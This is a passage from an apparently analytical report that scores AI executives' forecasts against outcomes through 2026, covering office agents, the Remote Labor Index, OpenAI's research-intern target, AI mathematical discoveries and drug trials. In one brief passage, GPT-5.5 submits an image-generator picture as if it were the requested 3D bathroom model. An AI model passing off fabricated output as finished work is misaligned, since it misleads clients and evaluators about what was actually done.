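Amodei's Davos claim was a new prediction, so date drift does not apply to it. In March 2025, he said AI was twelve months away from writing "essentially all" of the code. At Davos ten months later, he said it was six to twelve months away from doing all the engineering. He had distinguished between these two achievements from the beginning. Treating them as the same prediction would give a date drift of between 0.4 and 1.

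## AI agents doing office work

Programmers were among the first office workers to hand whole tasks to AI agents. In 2025 and 2026, several executives predicted that agents would soon do much other office work too. Some of these predictions were about what AI would be able to do, some about what companies would install, and some about how much companies would produce, so one can come true years before another.

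For an agent that handles expense claims, the capability exists once a model can check a claim, chase a missing receipt and approve the payment about as well as a clerk. The product exists once a company can buy the agent and connect it to its accounts. The economic effect comes when the company's cost per claim falls, which may never happen if a clerk has to check everything the agent does.

Three people made the main predictions: Altman; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer; and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division.

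| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, July 2023 | An AI could make $1 million from $100,000 by selling goods online | July 2025 at the earliest | Capability |
| Altman, January 2025 | The first agents may join the workforce | End of 2025 | Product |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents may materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Economic effect |
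| Clinton, April 2025 | AI employees will begin to appear on company networks | April 2026 | Product |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | AI will fully automate most white-collar tasks | February to August 2027 | Capability and economic effect |

### Did agents join the workforce in 2025?

On 6 January 2025, Altman (2025) wrote on his blog that "we may see" the first AI agents "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The AI Forecast Ledger marks the whole sentence "missed", but the two parts need separate verdicts because agents could join the workforce without materially changing companies' output.

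In later posts, he made more modest claims. In February, he wrote that agents would "eventually" feel like virtual co-workers, that a software engineering agent would need a lot of human supervision, and that people would mostly spend 2025 as they had spent 2024. In June, he wrote that the year had already "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work", giving programming as his example.

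Programming is also the best evidence in his favour. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and by October AI was writing about half of the company's merged code. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which operates websites and other software for its user. On the charitable reading, which requires only that a few agents do real work at some companies, the first part of the claim came true on time.

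Read strictly, Altman's prediction was that a company could give an agent a project much as it would give one to an employee, and not only in programming. The computer scientist Newport read it that way in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* and concluded in January 2026 that it had not come true. He described ChatGPT agent spending fourteen minutes trying and failing to pick an option from a drop-down menu on a property website. Newport made an exception for coding agents but treated them as an achievement of earlier years. However, Claude Code came out the month after Altman's post, so it belongs among the results of 2025.

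On the strict reading, AI agents did not reach the predicted level in 2025. One drop-down menu is weak evidence for that, but there is a much better test.

### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI agents could complete freelance projects well enough for a client to accept the result. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, and bought samples of their past projects. After adding a few projects from elsewhere and discarding unsuitable ones, they had 240. Typical fields were architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours.

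An agent receives the client's brief and accompanying files. Three people then compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 6 of 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. ChatGPT agent completed 3. The judges found that 46 percent of the agents' work was of poor quality and 36 percent was incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the brief called for eight minutes. The projects Manus completed were cheaper than average, having cost $1,720 in total, about 1.2 percent of the price of the whole set.

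Thirteen months later, the best score was more than sixteen times as high. The middle rows below come from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that built the index with the data company Scale AI. The last four rows come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Results published | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
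| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| By November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| By November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| By November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The rise to mid-2026 came partly from better models and partly from a better set-up. The testers gave each agent a virtual computer with more than thirty professional programs, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. A company could use the same set-up, so the gains are real for customers, but not all of these improvements can be made again.

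Checking the work also takes skill. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge, which passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the 6.3 percent that people had passed. An employer who relied on a similar automatic check would accept a lot of bad work. Paying an expert to check everything would reduce the savings from using AI.

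The index also shows why the trend in programming is a poor guide to other office work. In programming, tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI, so researchers can describe progress by the length of task a model can handle. On the freelance projects, the success rate did not fall as project length increased. Models quickly finished some digital art that would take a person hours but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

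### The same claim a year later

When Newport judged Altman's claim, the best agents were completing about one freelance project in forty. Newport concluded that nobody knew how to build the promised digital employees, and he quoted Gary Marcus as saying that the language models behind the agents would never be able to deliver them. Within a year, by November 2026, the best model of that kind was completing about two in five projects to a professional standard. On the strict reading Altman was still wrong about 2025, but he seems to have been right about the direction and too early by a year or more.

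How premature Altman's prediction was depends on the kind of work. By August 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic were working several times as many hours as the staff. If that counts as joining the workforce, the first part of his claim took at most nineteen months to come true instead of twelve, a slip ratio of about 1.6. If agents must also have joined the workforce in fields such as architecture and bookkeeping, the claim has not yet come true, because their rejection rate of three projects in five would soon leave a freelancer without clients.

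Agents have also reached the general public. In October 2026, CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* reported Zuckerberg's statement that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Meta's agent, Muse, within a month and a half. In December, OpenAI opened its own agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. Newport recalls that Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, had promised that ChatGPT would do much the same in 2025, including booking hotel rooms and filling in paperwork.

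These launches show that a product has shipped and that many people are curious about it, but not whether it increases output. The 10 million includes anyone who set up an agent and used it once to order groceries, which doesn't help any company produce more.

### Did agents change what companies produce?

Employers' announcements are nearly useless as evidence for the second part of Altman's claim. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said in March 2026 that almost every company making layoffs was blaming AI, "whether or not it really is about AI". A company that hired too many people has an obvious reason to blame AI instead.

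The clearest signs of a change come from AI companies. Anthropic's research staff estimated a fourfold gain in March 2026, and even half of that would be a material change. On a charitable reading, in which a few early adopters are enough, the second part of the claim is therefore "late" by about three months, with a slip ratio of about 1.2. This rating depends on the staff's own estimates, and their company sells the product in question.

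For companies in general, the best evidence from before 2025 is the *Science* study of programmers, which found only a small gain even in the occupation where AI was strongest. More recent research is mostly about jobs. MEXC reported in 2026 that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had found "little indication" of a distinct fall in demand for workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

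However, the number of jobs is an imperfect measure of output, because a firm can produce more without cutting staff, or cut staff and produce the same amount. A proper test would compare sales or production per worker at firms that adopted agents early with those at similar firms that did not. Without such results, the strict verdict on the second part is "not reached" for both 2025 and 2026, though the verdict for 2026 is more tentative because the agents were much better by then.

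In May 2026, Altman told a conference in Sydney that he had expected far more jobs to disappear by then. Small's *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a 'Jobs Apocalypse'* quotes him as being "delighted to be wrong about this". His January 2025 sentence didn't mention job losses, so this admission doesn't settle whether that prediction was right. But it suggests that he overestimated how fast the economy would change more than how fast the technology would improve, which fits Brooks's account of why predicted dates slip.

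AI's economic effects should appear first in freelance work, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer just stops posting jobs. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT came out, demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7 percent. Education, experience and ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, and hourly rate became more useful.

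Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting its business in contracts worth $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Entry-level postings fell by 29.3 percent in the first half of the year. But postings of all kinds fell by 19.1 percent, so much of the entry-level decline may have had causes other than AI.

Some demand moved to other kinds of work. Huxiu reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 percent in a year while the average payment fell by 13 percent, which implies that clients spent about 65 percent more on such work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

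Clients were already posting fewer small jobs in early 2026, which is surprising because the best agents could then complete only about 4 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Clients probably didn't need an agent that could do the whole job. Someone who wants a leaflet translated can paste it into a chatbot and tidy up the result, and the freelancer still loses the work. AI can therefore have an economic effect well before it can fully automate a job, as long as the customer is willing to do the rest.

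### AI employees with their own passwords

On 22 April 2025, Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away* reported, based on an interview with Clinton, that Anthropic expected AI-powered virtual employees to begin operating on corporate networks "in the next year". Clinton said a virtual employee would have its own memories, a role in the company, and its own corporate account and password. It would also work with far more autonomy than ordinary agents, which do one kind of task, such as responding to reports of suspicious emails.

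The forecast is the reporter's paraphrase, and Clinton's quoted remarks are about the unsolved security problems. He asked who is responsible if an agent that has been running for a couple of weeks breaks into the system where the company tests its code. A day later, Nolan (2025), in *AI employees with ‘memories’ and company passwords are a year away*, wrote below the headline only that such employees "could be" a year away.

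Either way, the deadline was 22 April 2026. The definition is unusually precise, since an account belongs either to an agent or to a person. But "begin" is vague, and on a charitable reading the claim required only a handful of companies to have given an agent an account and a standing job. Security firms were already selling tools to manage accounts that belonged to software, so this condition was easy to meet, and the claim may well have come true.

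The strict reading requires virtual employees that do a job with the autonomy Clinton described, at enough companies that security staff treat them as a normal problem. Agents were not good enough for that in April 2026. Even in mid-2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was only 15.8 percent, and its projects are simpler than a job because each comes with a complete brief. The verdict on this reading is "not reached".

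The agents that became common later in 2026 mostly resemble assistants more than employees. Dots uses its owner's accounts, and the interactive agents that outwork Anthropic's staff do tasks that the staff give them. This may be partly deliberate, because a company that lets an agent use a person's account always has a person to hold responsible, which avoids the problem Clinton raised.

### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

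Suleyman (2023) made an earlier prediction in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, which proposed testing an AI by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. People would still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the papers. He wrote that something like this "could be as little as two years away".

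He was running the start-up Inflection AI at the time and joined Microsoft the next year, so the claim falls just outside the group of companies considered here. It is also hard to prove wrong, because "as little as two years" gives only the earliest date he thought possible.

Taken as a forecast for July 2025, Suleyman's test was "not reached". Three months after that date, the best agents failed more than 97 percent of single freelance projects. His test requires a series of many projects of that size, and one bad contract could lose all the money. The nearest real case is Medvi, the online seller of weight-loss drugs, but a person ran it and other companies did much of the work.

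An AI could pass Suleyman's test by luck. If a thousand people each gave an AI $100,000 and one of the AIs made $1 million, the public would probably hear only about that one. A fair version of the test would register every attempt in advance and count the failures. Suleyman also thought there should probably be a pause before anyone released such a system, so a lack of attempts may reflect caution as well as a lack of ability.

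### Most white-collar tasks by August 2027

In February 2026, Suleyman made a much larger claim to the Financial Times. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as expecting "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, and said that most of their tasks would be "fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months. TechSpot reproduces the newspaper's announcement of the interview, dated 12 February. Counting from that date, the deadline falls between 12 February and 12 August 2027, so the prediction can't be judged yet.

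News reports treated his prediction about tasks as a prediction about jobs. The Decoder wrote that he was predicting "the end of traditional white-collar work", and Fortune (2026) wrote that graduates of law and business schools would be "out of luck". But an AI could automate most of the tasks in a job and still leave most of the work to a person. Suppose a lawyer does 100 tasks in a forty-hour week. Sixty are short emails and look-ups that take ten minutes each, and the other forty take forty-five minutes each. An AI that did all sixty short tasks would automate most of her tasks but save her only ten hours, a quarter of her week.

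Anyone scoring the claim should therefore decide now whether "most" refers to the number of tasks or the hours they take. They should also score Suleyman's two statements separately, because AI could reach human-level performance while people still do the work, but full automation, in its plain meaning, requires that people have stopped doing it.

Researchers could test the capability much as Mazeika and colleagues tested agents on freelance projects. They would give the best agents a random sample of real tasks from the four occupations and have professionals judge the results without knowing who had done the work. Suleyman would be right if the professionals accepted more than half of the agents' results without corrections.

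The Remote Labor Index can't settle the question. It leaves out work that involves talking to clients, such as an accountant finding out what a client needs, and work done as part of a team. It therefore excludes project management, one of the four occupations he named. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed it and two similar benchmarks, and concluded that even high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

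Still, the index makes the claim less far-fetched than it seemed in February. If scores follow the same kind of S-curve as on SWE-bench, the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent implies that the best model will pass 50 percent around the end of 2026 and 90 percent around the end of August 2027, close to Suleyman's later deadline. The August 2027 date is probably too early, because progress slowed above 50 percent both on SWE-bench and in the share of Anthropic's code written by AI.

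Only employers' records can show whether tasks have been fully automated. The records would need to include how many tasks were completed from start to finish without a person, both at ordinary firms and at companies that sell AI. An accounting firm, for example, would need to count the tax returns it filed in the summer of 2027 that no accountant had opened.

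## AI as researcher: the research intern, discoveries and drug trials

AI companies can use agents in their own research without waiting for customers to adopt them. If slow adoption is the main reason predicted dates slip, as Brooks argues, forecasts about AI research should be more accurate than forecasts about accountants and lawyers. OpenAI provided a good test in October 2025, when it gave a date for an AI research intern.

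### The intern's job description

Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced the date on a livestream on 28 October 2025. Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as Chen later quoted him. He also said that OpenAI might fail at this. The company had just become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The change gave it new ways to raise money, according to ARY News' *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*, so the announcement came at a useful time for attracting investors.

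Both dates were targets, but calling a target plausible is also making a forecast, and The Information described the dates as Pachocki's "very specific prediction". Altman also called the first target a prediction, but only after it had been met. *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told developers in September 2026 that OpenAI had predicted a year earlier that it would meet the target within twelve months. If OpenAI had missed it, he could have said it was only a goal.

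OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the goal. By then, it had described the intern in three ways.

| Date | What the intern should be able to do | How much human help |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Research at the level of an intern | Not specified |
| March 2026 | Tasks that would take a person a few days | "Autonomous" |
| September 2026 | Well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Works "under human direction" |

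The March description comes from Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. OpenAI had therefore settled on "a few days" six months before the deadline and did not choose that length afterwards to fit its results. The September version raises the standard slightly, since a skilled researcher can do more in a few days than most people can.

In other respects, the standard became easier to meet. "Autonomous" became "under human direction", and the tasks now had to be well defined. In a post about the livestream, Altman had also written that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, a detail missing from the September announcement. But human interns also work under direction on problems that someone else has defined, so the September wording is a fair reading of what Altman said in October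 2025, though it is less ambitious than the March description.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's most quoted figure is 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the figure is equivalent to about one agent running around the clock for each researcher.

Running time measures an agent's effort but not its results. An agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that does useful work all night. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nevertheless described the figure as more than three days of "research output" per human day. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, was more careful and warned that the figure may sound like several additional researchers.

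Other measures show that researchers relied heavily on agents. By August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used over $7,000. One team stopped holding help sessions for colleagues with broken experiments because so few people came. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had grown too, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

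The best evidence for the intern claim is how often agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether each task was completed and to estimate how long it would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes from the success rate. If agents succeeded at 40 tasks, failed at 40 and had unclear results on 20, this method would give a success rate of 50 percent, although the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent.

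Three days' work, at eight hours a day, is 24 hours, several times longer than any of these tasks. A longer task also gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that ruins everything after it. OpenAI's September figures are therefore compatible with an agent that can do some tasks of this length, but they don't show how often it succeeds.

An update OpenAI published on 18 November allows a rough estimate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help.

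| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, doubling the length of the task multiplied the success rate by 35 ÷ 46, or about 0.76. If each further doubling has the same effect, the rate for tasks of 16 to 32 hours, or two to four working days, would be

35% × 0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 20%.

The same calculation for March gives 4 percent. On this estimate, agents could finish about one in five tasks that take a few days by themselves shortly after the deadline, and presumably more with some help. Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, similarly said in late September that the company's models completed over a third of day-long research tasks with no help.

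Even this may be too generous, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and are likely to keep those they expect an agent to get wrong. Success rates also vary widely by kind of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79 percent for monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers handed over equal numbers of each, agents would succeed at 52 percent of them. If monitoring grew to 70 percent of the tasks, the overall rate would rise to 63 percent without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's mix of tasks did change between March and October, so part of the rise in its success rates may have come from better choices about what to delegate.

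The verdict is "on time" on the charitable reading, which uses OpenAI's September definition. The announcement came 313 days after the livestream, compared with 337 days to the end of September, so the slip ratio is 0.93. This reading requires only that the system can do some tasks that take a few days, so a success rate of one in five is enough.

Under a strict reading, the target requires an intern that a supervisor can rely on. Companies usually give a human intern one project for a whole summer and expect most of it to work. No published figure shows agents doing anything comparable, and an intern who failed at four out of five tasks without help would not get a job offer. On this reading, the target was probably not reached in September, although the agents did many things no intern could, such as working on four problems at once through the night.

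### Who should grade the intern

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment. It accepted that the figures were probably accurate. But even with accurate figures, a company in this position can influence the verdict by finishing the definition after seeing what its system does well, or by announcing success in whichever month the evidence looks good enough.

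An outside assessor could first decide how many days count as "a few", how much help to allow and what success rate is enough. She could then draw a random sample of the tasks that researchers had given to agents, including those they abandoned, and ask other researchers to judge the results. To tell whether any improvement came from better models or from researchers delegating better, she could also give the models from January and August the same tasks. She would need access to OpenAI's internal records, but OpenAI would not have to publish its research.

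METR had this kind of access at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing performance data on released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and that they interviewed about fifteen employees. They were trying to find out how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before, and how much of the speedup was due to AI. OpenAI had answered a different question about its intern.

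They estimated that the models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result varied between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. They tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

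A survey in OpenAI's November update points to a gain of similar size. The median of 101 respondents said they would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If a team of ten would do as well with six people and the agents, the agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive. By then, agents were running for 5.7 workdays a day per researcher, so their running time had grown far out of proportion to their value. The two estimates may be close only by coincidence, because they come from different companies and measure different things, and the second relies on people's opinions of a tool they use all day.

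Outside assessments also have limits. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could tell readers about the removal and whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore have a better idea of how much they must take on trust than they do with OpenAI's intern.

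The assessment also showed that companies do not always exaggerate when they assess themselves. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the company had plausibly exceeded it. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

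A higher number would have been inconvenient for Anthropic in this case, because the company has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models had already crossed it. A company that wants to stay below a safety threshold has a reason to round down. OpenAI was presenting its intern as an achievement, and a company that wants to impress investors has a reason to round up, so any bias there was probably upward.

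Outside tests that do not depend on a company's records are reaching the limit of what they can measure. Anthropic reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks that would take a skilled person "at least" 16 hours, about the most METR could measure without new tasks. Sixteen hours is two working days, so METR's existing tasks stopped at about the length where OpenAI's claim begins. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

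In 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. Mythos Preview, announced in April, could handle tasks twice that long on METR's tests, so his prediction came true early. It was much easier to judge than a prediction about an intern because it gave a number of hours.

### The researcher due in March 2028

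OpenAI's second target is still open. Its date has not changed since October 2025, so its date drift is 0. However, its description has changed in much the same way as the intern's. On the livestream, Pachocki described a system that could deliver on larger research projects "autonomously". *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) took this to mean original research from start to finish. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it aimed to build an automated researcher that could work "under human supervision".

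Anyone judging the claim should decide before 2028 how much human supervision it allows. Under a loose definition, a person could choose every research question and review every result. The stricter definition in Kahn's article requires a system that can set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input than today's agents need.

OpenAI's agents seemed weakest at the part of research that separates these definitions. In August 2026, very little of the text they produced was high-level planning. In interviews for the November update, researchers still criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights about the first and largest stage of training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had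 "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

OpenAI might also miss the date on purpose. Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. If OpenAI slows down for this reason, the verdict in April 2028 will be "not reached", but the miss will be weak evidence that he and Altman misjudged the technology.

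### Discoveries that came sooner than expected

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the company as "pretty confident" that it would have systems capable of more significant discoveries in 2028 and beyond, though it admitted it could be wrong. Altman had made a similar forecast in June 2025, when he wrote that systems that could figure out novel insights would likely arrive in 2026.

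AI was making small discoveries well before the end of 2026. Patwardhan said in September that OpenAI's models had helped solve more than 100 mathematical problems that had been open for decades. On 6 October, the company published a collection of results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The remaining results still go well beyond what OpenAI had forecast.

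In November 2026, three much larger results followed within weeks of each other.

The best known is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough values of *s* is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Riemann's hypothesis is that, apart from some easily found exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is ½. If true, it tightly limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula estimates their number to within about 1.1 million.

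The second result concerns minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total cost or length, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding one in time proportional to the number of possible links, without using random choices. Computer scientists had looked for such a method for decades. According to a blog post that month by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

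The third is a set of results about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some new encryption systems rely on the difficulty of problems such as finding the shortest distance between two points in a lattice. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model, with computer-checked proofs. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems far faster than expected, in a time that grows more slowly than exponentially. The other three support the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its initial assessment that the algorithm does not break the American lattice-based encryption standards.

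OpenAI's forecast of very small discoveries in 2026 and Altman's forecast of novel insights both came true on time, but these discoveries were much larger than OpenAI had forecast for that year. OpenAI's forecast of more significant discoveries came true early. It took about 12 months from November 2025, compared with about 26 months to the start of 2028, so the slip ratio is a little under 0.5.

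OpenAI forecast "very small" discoveries for 2026 and "more significant" ones for 2028, so a reader would not have expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. OpenAI could reply that it named a date by which it was confident and never ruled out an earlier one, which is a fair reading of "2028 and beyond" on its own.

In 2024, Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of these seven famous problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. The forecast looked reckless at the time, and it failed, for a Brier score of 0.36. But AI solved one of the problems about eleven months after his deadline, so he was about as close as OpenAI, whose predicted date for significant discoveries was more than a year too late.

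This fits poorly with the theory that commercial interest explains executives' errors. OpenAI raises money by promising impressive AI, yet its forecast was too modest about its most impressive results. The setting may have made a difference. OpenAI made the forecast in a written company statement, where bold dates attract less attention than in a podcast and more people can ask for a caveat.

Predictions of a discovery are also easier to fulfil than predictions about the share of work that AI will do. AI has to write nine lines in ten before anyone can say that it writes 90 percent of the code, but a single success is enough for a discovery. If a model has a probability *q* of solving each of *n* open problems, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it solves at least one is

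1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

A model with a 1 percent chance of solving each of 500 problems has a 99.3 percent chance of solving at least one. A forecaster who judges the model by its usual performance will therefore expect its first discovery too late. Mathematics suits such low-odds attempts especially well because a company can try many problems at once, and a computer can reject failed proofs if they are written in a suitable formal language.

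Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test that the 2026 results do not meet. In 2025, he said an AI with general intelligence should be able to come up with a conjecture as deep as the Riemann hypothesis, as well as prove existing conjectures. He thought this was probably three to five years away, so the prediction remains open until at least 2028.

### Waiting for the first dose

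Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a company that Google's parent, Alphabet, set up in 2021 to design drugs with AI. In January 2025, he expected Isomorphic's drugs to be in clinical trials by the end of that year. In January 2026, he put the first trials at the end of 2026.

The predicted date had moved back one year in one year, a date drift of 1, the same as for self-driving cars. Two statements are too few to establish a pattern, and a single laboratory setback could explain the change. But the first claim missed its deadline. Even if the first person took a dose on the last day of 2026, the slip ratio would be about 2.

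The first dose is the best event to judge the claim by, because a company can announce a trial or get permission for one months before anyone takes the drug. Many trials give the first dose to healthy volunteers, although cancer drug trials usually begin with patients.

A model can generate thousands of candidate molecules in a day, but chemists then have to make the promising ones and test them on cells. A molecule that binds well to its target may break down in the liver, fail to reach the right tissue or be too hard to manufacture. For the few without these problems, a company must give animals repeated doses for weeks or months, check them for damage, and produce a pure and stable batch for human use. In the United States, it then submits its results to the Food and Drug Administration, which has 30 days to object. An ethics board there must also approve the trial before the company recruits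 anyone.

More computing power does little to shorten these steps. Suppose a drug takes three years to design and another eighteen months to prepare for testing in people. If AI makes the design ten times faster, the total falls from 54 months to 21.6. The whole project is only two and a half times as fast, and most of the remaining time is spent in laboratories. If the animals then show signs of poisoning, the company may have to choose another molecule and repeat much of the work. One such failure could account for the year that Isomorphic lost.

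Regulators insist on these steps because mistakes in medicine are much harder to undo than mistakes in mathematics. OpenAI withdrew its three faulty manuscripts a day after publishing them, and nobody was hurt, but a drug company can't undo a dose that someone has already taken. So the first trial of a new drug usually starts by giving a few people a small dose, and doctors wait to see how they respond before giving anyone more.

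The delays continue after the first dose. A drug usually goes through three phases of trials, which together often take six years or more. They test whether the drug is safe, whether it seems to work and whether it works in a large group of patients. A drug for a slowly developing disease needs long trials however quickly AI designed it, because doctors have to wait to see whether patients get worse.

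In 2025, Hassabis said that AI might help to cure all disease "within the next decade or so". If trials keep taking six years, a cure would have to enter its first trial by about 2029 to reach patients by 2035.

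## Loosely worded claims: general ability, false answers and bioweapons help

Executives have predicted when AI would become as capable as an educated person and when it would stop making things up, but neither event has a date that anyone can look up. A judge can still score such a claim by writing down two or three tests that a reasonable listener might have had in mind and applying each one. The loose wording doesn't affect the score if every test gives the same result. If the results differ, the judge should report the result of each test.

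Some remarks are too vague for any event to prove them false. Ma's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (2026) contains two versions of one. The headline continues with "Something terrifying could happen in a matter of months", while the quotation below it is milder and predicts "quite scary" capabilities within six months to a year.

### Will models stop making things up?

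Researchers call a confident false statement by a model a hallucination. In June 2023, Suleyman, then running Inflection AI, wrote on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz recounts in *AI gets accurate* that Yudkowsky replied "Bet?" and Marcus offered to bet $25,000. Marcus then reported that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" to mean a model that "still goofs 20% of the time". Marcus's account of the definition deserves some caution because he wanted to bet against Suleyman.

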